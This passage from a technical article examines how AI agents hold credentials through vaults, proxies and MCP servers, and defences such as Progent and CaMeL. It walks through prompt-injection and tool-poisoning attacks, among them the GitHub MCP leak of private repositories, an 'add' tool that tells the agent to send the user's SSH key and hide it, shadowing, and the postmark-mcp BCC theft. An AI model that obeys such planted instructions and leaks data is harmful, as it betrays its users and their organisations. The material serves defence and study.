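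This gives the company one place to decide which agents may use which services, and to stop new access when an employee leaves. It also works for an agent that runs with nobody at a browser, provided the client still has a valid sign-in for the user. But the identity provider and the service must both support ID-JAG. According to Posta, few do, and GitHub does not accept these statements.

The exchange still ends with an access token, which the broker has to store unless it repeats the exchange for every call. Posta concludes that the consent page disappears but the vault remains. He is right, although a stolen copy of the vault may be less useful to a thief if the service issues only short-lived access tokens and no refresh tokens. The credential the broker uses to request new statements from the identity provider then needs the most protection.

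### Anthropic's Managed Agents

Anthropic's hosted service, Managed Agents, uses several of these parts. When Anthropic redesigned the single-container version, it moved the software that runs the agent's loop out of the sandbox. When the model calls an MCP tool, a separate proxy receives a token associated with the session, fetches the matching credential from a vault and calls the external service. Neither the sandbox nor the loop software handles the credential.

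Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* describes a vault for each end user, which can hold up to 20 credentials. The customer's application specifies the vault when it starts a session, and Anthropic renews expired OAuth tokens. The application can replace a stored secret but can't read it back. But if the application specifies the wrong vault, the agent gets another user's access.

For command-line tools, Anthropic uses placeholder substitution, which the developer can limit to certain hosts and to request headers. Unless the developer sets a location, Anthropic also substitutes the secret in the request body, which allows the emailed-key attack described for proxies.

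If a program in the sandbox uses a stored secret to obtain a new token, substitution does not hide that token. Anthropic advises customers to exchange the secret for the token themselves and store the token in the vault.

Managed Agents periodically rereads the vault during a session, so replacing or deleting a credential takes effect without a restart. The customer still has to revoke the old credential at the service that issued it.

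Pluto Security's *Securing Claude Managed Agents* describes an outside examination from April 2026. The firm ran agents in the sandbox and tried to bypass its network proxy by connecting directly and by contacting the address that gives out cloud credentials, but every attempt failed. The firm reports that vault credentials never enter the sandbox, but that agents can read mounted files and ordinary environment variables there. It also found that new environments could connect to any site by default, so a manipulated agent could send those files anywhere.

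Pluto Security found weaker controls over the customer's own staff. There were no separate roles, and one API key gave access to all the agents, sessions and logs in a workspace. A developer's leaked key could therefore expose far more than that developer's own project.

OpenAI documents a similar arrangement for its hosted agents. OpenAI itself uses the stored credentials to make MCP connections, and a network proxy replaces placeholders with the real credentials in requests from the sandbox to approved hosts.

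### Can code in the sandbox read the repository token?

Managed Agents treats repositories differently from MCP services. The customer supplies a GitHub token when starting a session, and Anthropic uses it to copy the repository into the sandbox. Anthropic's engineers wrote that they wire the token "into the local git remote", the setting that tells `git` where to push changes. Ordinarily, that could mean writing the token into a configuration file that any program in the sandbox can open, but the engineers claim in the same article that tokens are never reachable from the sandbox.

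Anthropic's current documentation does not rule out a readable copy of the token in the sandbox. *Accessing GitHub* explains that the token is used for both copying and pushing, that the API never returns it, and that customers can replace it during a session.

A third party's June 2026 copy of a file titled *Managed Agents* states that the token never enters the container, and that a proxy on Anthropic's side adds it to `git` traffic and to GitHub API requests for the attached repository. The file appears to belong to the developer instructions that Anthropic's *Claude API skill* describes, but a third party's copy is weaker evidence than Anthropic's own page. Anthropic's *Claude Code on the web* describes the same method for a related product, where GitHub credentials stay on Anthropic's servers and a proxy attaches them.

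On this evidence, code in the sandbox probably can't read the repository token. A customer can check by starting a session with a token for an empty test repository, then searching for that token in the environment, the `git` configuration and the rest of the file system.

A steered agent can push code with the token even if the token stays hidden. *Accessing GitHub* lists GitHub's broad `repo` scope for private repositories, while the reposted file recommends a fine-grained token that can only read or write a repository's contents. The fine-grained token is safer, and it should not include write permission if the agent only reads code.

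### Tunnels and customers' own sandboxes

Some companies want a hosted agent to use an MCP server inside their private network without giving that server a public address. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* introduced MCP tunnels for this, as a research preview that customers had to request. The customer runs a small gateway that makes one outgoing connection, and the agent's calls reach the internal server through that connection, so the customer doesn't have to open its firewall to incoming connections.

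With the tunnel, an outsider scanning the internet can't find the server, and the server can keep its database password inside the company's network. But the tunnel doesn't filter out unsafe calls, so if the server offers a general SQL tool, a manipulated agent can still use it.

Anthropic also lets customers run the sandbox on their own machines or with another hosting company, while the agent's loop stays on Anthropic's infrastructure. Customers can still use placeholders there if they run their own proxy to replace them with real credentials. Anthropic's *Security model* makes customers responsible for hardening this sandbox and controlling its outgoing connections. Pluto Security's findings about Anthropic's network controls therefore do not apply to this sandbox, and customers have to repeat those tests on their own networks.

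## When the agent misuses access without seeing the key

An intermediary that hides a key can still become a confused deputy if an attacker steers the agent. In the issue-sorting example, the attacker can publish private text this way without stealing a token.

Suppose the company also has the agent check whether each issue reports a bug the engineers already know about. The agent compares the issue with `known-bugs.md`, a file in the private repository `example/internal`, and replies with a short public comment. The file also describes unfixed security flaws. A stranger opens an issue that leads the agent to quote the file in its reply. The agent fetches the file and posts the passage, using permissions it needs for its job. The proxy adds the GitHub token to each request, and the token stays secret.

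### The GitHub demonstration of May 2025

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a demonstration very close to this example. The researchers used GitHub's official MCP server to connect Anthropic's Claude Desktop to a GitHub account with several private repositories and a public one containing a Pacman game. They then planted instructions in an issue on the public repository and asked the agent, which ran on Claude 4 Opus, to look at the open issues.

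The agent read the planted issue, fetched information from the private repositories and put it in a pull request (a proposed code change) on the public repository. Anyone could then read about the user's private projects, salary and plan to move to South America. The researchers attacked their own demonstration repositories, so they showed that the attack worked but not that criminals have used it.

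In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, a commentary on the demonstration, Willison says the agent had the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send information out. GitHub's server had no fault in its code and carried out calls that the token permitted. Invariant Labs concludes that GitHub can't solve the problem by changing the server.

A server can't control what an agent does with text already in its context. But whoever creates the token can limit which repositories the agent can access, and a token for the public repository alone would have left it with nothing private to publish. Invariant Labs also recommends limiting the agent to the repositories it needs, but objects that fixed token permissions often get in the way of useful work. It sells a product that enforces more flexible rules, so it has a commercial interest in that objection.

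Since then, models have become better at ignoring simple planted instructions. In *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), a standard attack text succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 in only 0.3 per cent of cases, even with no added defence. Attackers who can try repeatedly succeed much more often. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's own results for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding environments, where the success rate was 4.7 per cent with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63 per cent with a hundred. On a public repository, a stranger can make another attempt with each issue the company lets them open. Anthropic has released stronger models since Opus 4.5, but *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that frontier models still follow planted instructions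 when attacking agents share notes as they search for wording that works.

### Checking each request

An intermediary can refuse requests that the agent's task doesn't need. Depending on how well it understands the service, it can check:

- the tool, or the method and path of an ordinary web request
- the arguments, such as which label the agent wants to add
- the amount, such as the size of a refund or the number of records in a reply
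- the rate, meaning how many calls the agent makes in an hour
- the destination, such as a Slack channel or an email address
- the rights of the user, so that an agent working for Alice can't open a file that Alice can't open herself

A small policy for the issue-sorter's GitHub access might look like this, with `*` standing for an issue number:

```
Host: api.github.com
Refuse anything not listed.

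GET   /repos/example/app/issues/*
GET   /repos/example/internal/contents/known-bugs.md
POST  /repos/example/app/issues/*/labels
        labels: only "bug", "feature" or "question"
POST  /repos/example/app/issues/*/comments
        body: at most 500 characters
        rate: one per issue, 20 per hour
```

Suppose the agent asks to add the label `bug` to issue 42. The method and path match the third rule and the label is on the list, so the proxy adds the token and forwards the request. Now suppose a planted issue leads the agent to request `customers.csv` from the private repository. The token would permit this, but no rule covers that path, so the proxy blocks the request before it reaches GitHub.

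Such checks are easy to write badly. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) tested four programs that approve or refuse an agent's tool calls, using the same 33 harmful variants for each. Some variants hid a second recipient in a list or used a path that led outside the permitted folder. A list of allowed tools let 27 of the variants through. Simple argument checks let through 18, and more careful argument checks let through 6. A version that tied permissions to the user's request and restricted where confidential data could go let through one.

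The researchers then tried the strictest version with two small open models from the Qwen2.5 family. The models proposed the attacker's call in 64 and 84 per cent of the attack runs, but the program let the attack succeed in 1.3 and 7.7 per cent. The attack texts were fixed in advance, so a determined attacker might succeed more often.

### A harmful comment that passes every check

The policy allows the agent to post either of these comments on issue 42:

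```
{"body": "Thanks. We know about this and are working on a fix."}

{"body": "Thanks. We know about this: reset links work twice."}
```

The second comment discloses an unfixed flaw that could let someone take over an account. Each comment goes to the right issue, stays under 500 characters and counts as one request. The policy could not distinguish them without information about which facts the company has already made public.

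The proxy could search each comment for passages from `known-bugs.md`, but the agent can paraphrase or translate them. The limits on length and rate only slow the leak. Twenty 500-character comments an hour still carry 10,000 characters, and an attacker can get around the limit of one comment per issue by opening more issues.

Aljumaily and colleagues found the same kind of gap in their strictest program, which still allowed permitted calls with bad contents, such as a report with false statements or an email with a fraudulent link. They conclude that more argument checking can't remove such calls. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives a similar example, in which an agent with permission to send email puts sensitive data in a plausible message.

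For the issue-sorter, the company can replace free text with four fixed replies. The tool would then accept only a number from one to four, and the server would post the matching reply. An attacker could still learn something from the agent's choice, but each choice reveals at most two bits of information, far too little to copy a file in a few comments. However, the agent could no longer ask a useful question in its own words.

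### Rules that depend on what the agent has read

A rule can also take account of earlier calls. The comment about reset links is dangerous because the agent has read a private file, so the company could add this to the policy:

```
After any read from example/internal:
    mark the session "private"

If the session is marked "private":
    refuse comments on example/app
```

The agent can still comment on public issues before it opens the private repository. Once it has opened `known-bugs.md`, the proxy refuses every public comment, whatever the wording. Invariant Labs proposes a related rule that lets an agent use only one repository per session. The rule checks the repository named in each call and stops the agent if it differs from the one in earlier calls. This would have prevented the Pacman leak, but it wouldn't stop an agent from copying private text to Slack or another service the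 rule doesn't cover.

A proxy that examines requests one at a time can't apply rules of this kind. The request to post the comment contains a method, a path and some text, none of which shows that the agent opened a private file ten minutes earlier. The proxy would need to keep a history of each session and share it with every other copy of the proxy. That history would also have to include data the agent read without going through the proxy, such as a file already copied into the sandbox or a result from another MCP server. The host application is better placed to keep this history because it assembles everything the model reads.

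The policy component in Hartman's CB4A broker design keeps no memory of its own between requests, although it does receive a record of each agent's usual access. That record can reveal an unusual request for a token, but not which text the agent read with an earlier token.

Marking the session prevents the leak, but it also keeps the agent from doing its job, which requires checking the private file before replying. The company could divide the work between two sessions. One reads public issues and comments on them, with no access to the private repository. The other reads the issues and `known-bugs.md`, but can write only to the staff's Slack channel. The two sessions mustn't exchange free text, because it could carry private notes into the public one. Hartman recommends watching for cases like this, where several agents' individually harmless actions together leak data.

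A session can also lose privileges when it reads untrusted data. Narisetty and colleagues trace the idea to Biba's model, an older scheme for protecting data from improper changes. A program that reads low-trust data drops to that level of trust and can no longer take high-trust actions. The issue-sorter would drop to the lowest level at its first step, because every task begins with a stranger's text. The company would then have to judge labelling an issue harmless enough for an agent that someone may already be influencing.

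Both kinds of rule depend on correct labels. Narisetty and colleagues point out that these systems generally trust whatever the user types, so the labels are wrong from the start if an attacker tricks the user into pasting hostile text. FIDES, one such system, also treats data as trusted if a developer forgets to label it.

### Progent and CaMeL

Two designs from 2025 enforce policies outside the model in different ways. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks every tool call against rules about the tool's name and arguments, and blocks any call that no rule allows. Since nobody could write a policy by hand for every task, a language model drafts one from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more.

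In one Progent example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy only lets the agent search for that email. The list includes sending a summary of recent emails over Slack, so the policy model proposes allowing three more tools. When the agent learns the user's Slack name, the policy model proposes limiting messages to that name. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outsider. No rule allows the agent to send email, so Progent blocks the call.

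The policy model reads untrusted text too, so an attacker may be able to influence its proposals. Progent therefore uses a solver, a program that settles questions of logic, to compare the old policy `P` with the proposed policy `P'`. If `A(P)` is the set of calls that a policy allows, the change takes effect automatically only when

`A(P') ⊆ A(P)`

The new policy may not allow any call that the old one refused. Any other change needs approval, either from a person or through a setting the user chose in advance.

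Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel, Slack and office tasks with planted attacks. With GPT-4o as the agent, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. On another test set, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent.

In these tests Progent automatically approved every proposed expansion, to imitate a careless user. The solver therefore blocked nothing, and the low attack rates depended on the policy model writing sensible rules. A policy drafted from the user's request alone, with no later changes, cut attack success on AgentDojo to 2.5 per cent. Shi and colleagues left out two attacks that steered the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel. They state that Progent can't stop an attack that uses only the privileges the task requires, and the comment about reset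 links is such an attack.

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) changes how the agent itself works. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on the design, one language model reads only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A separate model extracts values from untrusted material but can't give instructions to the planning model. An interpreter runs the program and tags every value with its sources and who may read it. A policy allows or refuses each tool call based on these tags.

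If the issue-sorter used CaMeL, text from `known-bugs.md` would be tagged as readable only by staff. The interpreter would block public comments containing that text but still allow comments made from other values. This is more precise than blocking every comment in the session. The CaMeL paper shows that some information can still escape indirectly, for instance when the program's next step depends on a private value.

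Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77 per cent of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended system, with no successful injections of the kind it was built to stop. CaMeL used nearly three times as many tokens, the units of text that customers pay for.

### Open-ended tasks and attackers who adapt

AgentDojo favours defences that fix a plan at the start. Only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way, according to *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026). *AgentDyn* presents a harder set of 60 tasks in shopping, GitHub work and daily life, paired with 560 attack cases. In these tasks, the agent has to follow helpful instructions that it finds as it goes, such as a request to log in before paying. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack and the percentage of attacks that succeeded.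 DRIFT, another 2025 design, makes a plan at the start and uses a language model to judge later changes to it.

| Defence | GPT-4o: tasks completed | GPT-4o: attacks successful | Gemini 2.5 Pro: tasks completed | Gemini 2.5 Pro: attacks successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3 | 37.8 | 51.7 | 20.6 |
| Progent | 6.7 | 1.7 | 25.0 | 1.6 |
| DRIFT | 30.0 | 0.8 | 36.7 | 1.1 |
| CaMeL | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

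CaMeL's attack success rate of zero means little here, because an agent that can't finish any task gives an attacker few opportunities. Its program couldn't adapt to what the agent found. Progent's policy model struggled to choose among a larger number of tools and blocked most of the useful ones. The researchers also told the agents not to ask users for confirmation, and some tasks might have succeeded if a person had been able to approve sensible requests.

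Li and colleagues used a standard attack text that doesn't change in response to a defence, and fixed attacks like this have misled researchers before. Narisetty and colleagues cite a study by Nasr and colleagues, who designed attacks against each of twelve published defences. Most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the twelve. Those defences relied on the model or on a filter to recognize planted text.

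AutoDojo tests both kinds of defence against an attacker who adapts. A language model writes a planted text, receives only its success rate, diagnoses what might have gone wrong and tries again, for six rounds. On agents running GPT-4o-mini, this raised the attack success rate against PIGuard, a filter for planted instructions, from zero to 28 per cent. The attacks succeeded 7.7 per cent of the time against Progent and 52.4 per cent against an agent with no defence. CaMeL gave the best overall protection of the ten defences, but reduced task completion more than any other on four of the five models tested. Progent reduced task completion by at most seven percentage points on these simpler tasks.

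A much smaller test by Narisetty and colleagues supports the same conclusion. With a Qwen2.5 model as the agent, Progent cut the attack success rate from 25.8 to 4.2 per cent, and an attack written with Progent in mind succeeded only 2.6 per cent of the time. The test used a single attack template on one weak model, and the researchers don't claim it is conclusive.

Ma and colleagues also found that vague requests are the most dangerous. They sorted tasks by whether the user specifies everything, the agent has to look up a detail such as an amount, or the user lets outside text determine the action, as in "do everything on my to-do list". A standard attack on an undefended GPT-4o-mini agent succeeded 87.5 per cent of the time on tasks that left the action open, compared with 63.9 and 43.3 per cent on the other two kinds. Filters did badly on the open tasks because the attacker could write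 the planted text as one more item on the list. Progent and DRIFT kept attack success at or below 11 per cent on every kind of task, partly because their policies often allowed the agent only to read on the open ones.

The detailed AutoDojo results mostly concern small or older models, so the exact percentages may not hold for current frontier models. The comparison between defences is more useful. Limits outside the model held up better than filters under adaptive attack, but how much they restrict the agent's useful work depends heavily on how predictable the task is. The issue-sorter repeats the same few steps for every issue, so the company can write its policy by hand without restricting it much. A general assistant that takes on whatever its user asks can't have such a policy.

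### Asking a person

A person may be able to tell a proper comment from a harmful one when a policy can't, but only if the approval request shows the right information. A request to allow `add_comment` on issue 42 gives the person no reason to refuse. A better request would show the full comment, a notice that anyone on the internet will be able to read it, and the fact that the agent has just opened `known-bugs.md`. The intermediary should then send exactly the text the person approved, so the agent can't change it afterwards.

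Hartman's CB4A draft sorts requests for credentials into three tiers.

- In Tier 1, the broker approves low-risk requests automatically if they match the rules and the agent's usual behaviour. Hartman allows less than ten milliseconds for this.
- In Tier 2, a person receives a notification on their device about a request of moderate risk or one outside the usual pattern. If they don't answer within five minutes by default, the broker refuses.
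- In Tier 3, which covers destructive and administrative actions, the person must also prove their identity with a security key or similar device.

Under the draft, each request goes to someone responsible for the agent or the service, since that person is likely to know what the agent should be doing. The approver sees the agent's identity, the action, the permission and the agent's stated reason, but not the text of the message, because the agent is asking for a token and may not have written the message yet. The issue-sorter's approver would be agreeing to let it post in a channel without knowing what it will post. An approval step in the proxy or MCP server can show the finished text, so it suits this problem better.

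People also stop reading approval requests when they see too many. At the time of the GitHub demonstration, Claude Desktop asked users to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs reports, without giving figures, that many users had chosen "Always Allow" and stopped watching.

Even an attentive reviewer makes mistakes, and an attacker can keep asking. If a reviewer wrongly approves a harmful request with probability `m`, and each decision is independent, the chance that at least one of `n` requests gets through is

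`1 − (1 − m)^n`

If a check misses 10 per cent of harmful calls, an attacker who gets three tries succeeds 27 per cent of the time, and one who gets 25 tries succeeds 93 per cent. Aljumaily and colleagues simulated a reviewer who starts out catching 90 per cent of harmful calls and grows less careful as requests pile up. With no other check in place, a fully compromised model eventually got a severe action approved in every run. Even when the reviewer did not tire, the model succeeded in 92.6 per cent of runs.

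They suggest an approval budget, which makes the system refuse automatically after a fixed number of requests in one session. This limits an attacker's chances, but an attacker could also use up the budget and block approval for the agent's real work. Hartman proposes limiting how often an agent may ask, requiring breaks after a run of approvals, and sending harmless but suspicious-looking requests to test whether the approver is paying attention. He accepts that technical measures can't fully solve the problem.

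The choice of which calls a person reviews also matters. In the same simulation, sending only the most severe calls for review added nothing to the strictest program, because the program had already blocked them. Reviewing lower-risk writes once the agent had read untrusted text cut a compromised model's success rate from 23.1 to 8.7 per cent. That required 0.57 reviews per ordinary task, so an agent that handled a hundred issues overnight would leave about 57 review requests. These results depend on assumptions about how people behave, and the researchers didn't test any real reviewers.

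Progent needs approval less often, since only 6 per cent of its policy changes in the AgentDojo tests were expansions. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded. But the researchers assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness, so the result is close to the best that approval could achieve.

When an agent works overnight, the company can hold doubtful comments until morning and let the agent continue with the next issue, because a late reply to a bug report does little harm. An agent that has to act within minutes needs either a reviewer on duty or a policy narrow enough to work without one.

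### Least privilege and more capable models

The measured defences apply least privilege, a long-standing rule in computer security that a program should get only the access its task requires. Anthropic objects that narrow permissions assume limits on what Claude can do, and that similar assumptions have gone out of date. For example, its engineers added a workaround because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as its context filled up. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't have this problem, so the workaround became useless.

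The objection applies to permissions that seem harmless only because nobody has thought of a way to misuse them. Suppose the company lets an agent change code on a test branch, where mistakes don't affect customers. If each change starts an automatic build, and the build program holds the keys to the company's live servers, the agent can write code that makes the build program use them. Each new model is more likely to work this out on its own, and an attacker may suggest it to the agent in a planted issue.

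Other limits don't depend on what the model can work out. If GitHub issues a token for the public repository alone, it will refuse access to the private one however clever the agent is, unless the agent finds another credential or a flaw in GitHub. Aljumaily and colleagues simulated this difference by varying how easily the model obeyed planted text. From the most resistant model to the least, attack success rose from 2.2 to 98.2 per cent against a warning in the prompt, and from 0.5 to 7.7 per cent against their strictest program.

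Anthropic's argument is therefore a good reason to keep even a limited token out of the sandbox, but not to issue a broad one. A company also can't judge a permission by the call alone. Before it lets the agent write anywhere, it needs to find out what each write triggers, including builds, notifications and other agents that will read the text.

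## Servers that deceive the agent or change after approval

An MCP server can limit what an agent does with a key only if the server is trustworthy. Suppose many of the public issues arrive in other languages, so an engineer connects the issue-sorter to a translation server that a stranger published. The server offers one tool, `translate`, which takes a text and a language.

The stranger wrote the tool's description, which enters the model's context before the agent has used the tool. The server receives every text the agent sends for translation, and its replies also enter the context. The server may need a credential, such as a key for a paid translation service, and whoever controls the server can use that key without waiting for a call from the agent.

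A server can betray its users in four main ways.

- In tool poisoning, a tool's description contains hidden instructions to the model.
- In shadowing, a tool on one server imitates a tool on another, or its description changes how the agent uses the other tool.
- In a rug pull, the server offers an honest description until the user has approved it, and a different one afterwards.
- In a malicious package update, the developer changes the server's code, and the descriptions may stay exactly the same.

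An attacker can combine these attacks, for instance by using a rug pull to deliver a poisoned description. They need separate names because a check on descriptions can detect a rug pull but will miss a change in the server's code.

### Instructions in a tool description

Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) describes an experiment that connected Cursor, a coding application, to a server with a single tool, `add`. The tool added two numbers and also took a text argument called `sidenote`. According to its description, the tool would fail unless the agent first read Cursor's MCP configuration file and the user's SSH key, which gives access to other machines, and passed the contents of both as `sidenote`. The description also included an instruction to hide this behind an explanation of arithmetic.

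The agent read the files and sent them to the server. The user had to confirm the call in Cursor, but the dialog did not show the whole input, so the user could not see the SSH key in it. The configuration file often contains keys used by other MCP servers, so a tool for adding numbers could collect a GitHub token. A proxy that blocks unknown destinations would not have helped, because the agent sent the secrets in an ordinary call to a server the user had approved. The attack would have failed if the agent's account had been unable to read the files.

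*MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026) is the newest large test of such attacks. It covered 12 agent frameworks, 18 models and 45 attack scenarios, or 9,720 combinations, with real tool calls. Attacks succeeded 22.9 per cent of the time. In about two-thirds of the successes, the only evidence was that the agent had made the call the attacker wanted. The researchers confirmed that a secret had reached the attacker in 12.1 per cent of the successes, a little under 3 per cent of all tests.

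Attacks succeeded 0.4 per cent of the time against Claude Fable 5 and 49.7 per cent against Amazon Nova Pro. None of the 12 frameworks had a deliberate defence against tool poisoning, so protection depended largely on the model, and a company that switches to a cheaper one may lose most of its protection without changing anything else. The 0.4 per cent figure comes from 45 prepared scenarios, and attackers who adapt their wording have succeeded much more often with planted documents.

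*Weighing the Envelope* (2026) summarizes an earlier benchmark, MCPTox, which used 1,348 malicious cases built on 45 real servers and found that more capable models were often easier to exploit, perhaps because they follow instructions more reliably. The result for Claude Fable 5 shows that a capable model need not have this weakness.

Better models may not help when an attack targets the way tools are registered rather than the model's judgement. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) tested a related system in which web pages offer tools to an agent in the browser. One attack that used a misleading description succeeded 59 per cent of the time on average against GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, down from 74 per cent against two older models. Two attacks on the registration mechanism still succeeded 94 and 100 per cent of the time against the same three models.

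### How one server influences another

In a second experiment, Invariant Labs connected Cursor to two servers, a trusted one that could send email and a hostile one that again offered a tool for adding numbers. The hostile tool's description included a claim that, for technical reasons, every email had to go to a particular address, which belonged to the attacker. When the user asked the agent to email someone else, it sent the message to the attacker.

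The attack worked through the context that the two servers share, so the agent never had to call the hostile tool. The email server received a valid request and used its own credential as intended. The hostile server neither held that credential nor contacted the email server. Separate credentials stop the operator of one server from using another's key directly, but that operator can still steer an agent that has access to both servers.

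Tool results can have the same effect. The translation server could translate an issue accurately but add a one-sentence instruction for the agent to quote `known-bugs.md` in its reply.

Shadowing by imitation depends on tool names. If two servers both offer `create_issue`, the host must choose which one receives the call. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) describes hosts that silently send such calls to the hostile server. A host can prevent this by identifying each tool by its server as well as its name, though a model may still choose the wrong tool because its name looks right.

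In *Breaking the Protocol*, Maloyan and Namiot (2026) measured how attacks spread between servers. They assembled 847 test cases, 710 from two existing collections of prompt injection tests and 137 new ones. They ran these on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B with five MCP servers. Four gave access to files, Git repositories, a database and Slack, and the fifth was deliberately hostile. For comparison, they gave the models equivalent tools as direct function calls, without MCP.

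Attacks that spread from one server to another succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time with MCP and 19.7 per cent without it. Maloyan and Namiot attribute the difference to MCP's lack of isolation between servers, but that explanation is incomplete because tools called directly normally return their results to a single context too. The experiment also does not show which feature of MCP caused the difference.

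In tests where the attacker controlled one server, attacks succeeded 47.8 per cent of the time when the agent used only that server, 58.4 per cent when it used two servers and 78.3 per cent when it used five. Each additional server gives the agent more data and actions that the hostile one can exploit.

In a further test, they restricted the flow of data between servers.

| Data flow between servers | Attacks successful (%) | Tasks completed (%) |
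|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted, as in MCP by default | 61.3 | 94.2 |
| Allowed if the user approves | 31.7 | 87.4 |
| Forbidden | 8.7 | 61.8 |

Asking the user to confirm data flows between servers cut successful attacks by almost half and lowered task completion from 94.2 to 87.4 per cent. Blocking those flows stopped most attacks, but the agent also failed at about a third of the tasks it could otherwise complete. Many legitimate tasks need data from two servers, such as reading a configuration file from one and then querying a database through another. A prompt telling the agent not to pass data between servers without confirmation was much less effective, and left attack success at 47.2 per cent.

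These models date from 2024, so attacks would probably succeed less often against current ones. The figures for user approval also assume that users read every request carefully, and Maloyan and Namiot acknowledge that users may not. The drop in completed tasks is less likely to go out of date, because a better model still can't finish a task if it isn't allowed to use the data.

### The postmark-mcp package

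In a real attack in September 2025, an MCP server stole email without deceiving the model. Postmark is a service that companies use to send email from their software. A developer with no connection to it published a package called `postmark-mcp` on npm, the main public registry of JavaScript software. According to Koi, the security company that found the attack, the developer had copied the code of Postmark's real MCP server from GitHub. Fifteen versions worked as expected, but version 1.0.16 added one line that sent the developer a hidden copy (BCC) of every email.

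Postmark's *Security Alert* confirms that the package impersonated the company and began copying emails in version 1.0.16. Postmark had not published its own MCP server on npm at the time, so users had no genuine package there to compare it with. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, also identifies 1.0.16 as the first malicious version.

The number of emails the developer received is unknown. Koi estimated 3,000 to 15,000 a day from about 300 organizations by assuming that a fifth of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use and that each user sent 10 to 50 emails a day. The Hacker News (2025) reports 1,643 downloads in total, and that the developer uploaded the package on 15 September and released the malicious version on 17 September. That two-day gap does not fit Koi's account of a tool that had become part of developers' daily work.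 Koi sells a product that detects such packages, so it benefits from a dramatic story.

The agent in this attack called the email tool with the correct recipient. The server then added another recipient, Postmark delivered both copies, and the agent received an ordinary success message. Even a model that ignored every planted instruction would not have detected the change. A credential proxy between the server and Postmark would still have added the key to the altered request, because it went to a permitted host. The proxy could have stopped the theft only with a rule about the email's contents, such as refusing any BCC address.

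The attacker never needed Postmark's API key, but could have collected other credentials from the emails, which might include password resets. Both Koi and Postmark advised users to replace any credentials they had sent by email. The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi made contact, but this did not remove it from computers where it was already installed.

A malicious package can also act before an agent uses it. OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026) describes `mcp-server-postgres`, an npm package whose name imitates the official MCP server for PostgreSQL. During installation, the package ran a script that sent the computer's host name to an outside address. The client has not requested the list of tools at that stage, so it has no descriptions to check.

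### Pinning versions and checking for changes

A company can pin a server by recording the exact version and a checksum of the package, so that an installer refuses anything else. A user who had pinned version 1.0.15 of `postmark-mcp` would not have received the malicious line automatically, but someone who first installed 1.0.16 would have pinned the malicious code. Pinning also holds back security fixes, so someone has to review new versions and decide when to upgrade.

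Many users never pin a server's code. Maloyan and Namiot examined 127 installation guides for MCP servers and found that 73 per cent told users to run code directly from a GitHub address without checking its integrity. Users can't pin the code of a remote server, because its operator decides what runs.

A client can still detect changes to what a remote server tells the model. When the user approves a tool, the client computes

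`fingerprint = SHA-256(name + description + input schema)`

and stores the result. It repeats the calculation whenever the server sends its list of tools, and blocks any tool whose fingerprint has changed until someone approves the new version. The schema has to be included because an attacker could leave the description alone and add an argument like `sidenote`, with instructions in the argument's own description.

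A matching fingerprint shows only that the text has not changed, so text that was deceptive from the start will still match. Fingerprinting also does not cover tool results, which change with every call. It would probably have missed the `postmark-mcp` attack, since Koi reports that the added line was the only change in version 1.0.16.

In June 2026, Microsoft used an invented example to show why a tool needs new approval after it changes. A finance team's agent uses an outside server to check suppliers' bank details. The server's developer changes the tool's description so that the agent attaches a summary of the last thirty unpaid invoices to its next call. The client accepts the new description without asking anyone. When an analyst asks about a supplier, the analyst gets a normal answer, but the server also sends the invoice summary to the attacker.

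Microsoft recommends reviewing a changed tool description as strictly as a change to the agent's own instructions. The reviewer needs to see the full old and new text, including anything the client normally hides. If the agent runs overnight, the client can disable the changed tool until morning. Reviewing descriptions one at a time can still miss an attack, because an attacker may split malicious instructions between several tools. *Labels Are Not Endpoints* (2026) cites ShareLock, a 2026 attack that does this.

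### Registries and signatures

A registry is a directory where people or programs find servers. It can check who is entitled to use a name, keep a history of versions and withdraw a server that proves harmful. A registry that reserved Postmark's name for whoever controls Postmark's web domain would have rejected the fake package. A company can also keep its own short list of reviewed servers, as Microsoft recommends, and enable only the tools each agent needs.

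Checking a publisher's identity is less useful against someone who publishes under their own name and later turns hostile. Koi describes the developer of `postmark-mcp` as a software engineer who used a real name and had many legitimate projects on GitHub, so an identity check alone might well have approved them.

Digital signatures have the same limitation. A publisher signs a file with a private key. Unless that key has been stolen, anyone with the matching public key can verify that the file came from the publisher and hasn't been altered since it was signed. The signature doesn't prove that the code is safe, and the developer could have signed version 1.0.16 just as validly as version 1.0.15. For a remote server, a signed document doesn't even show which code the operator is running.

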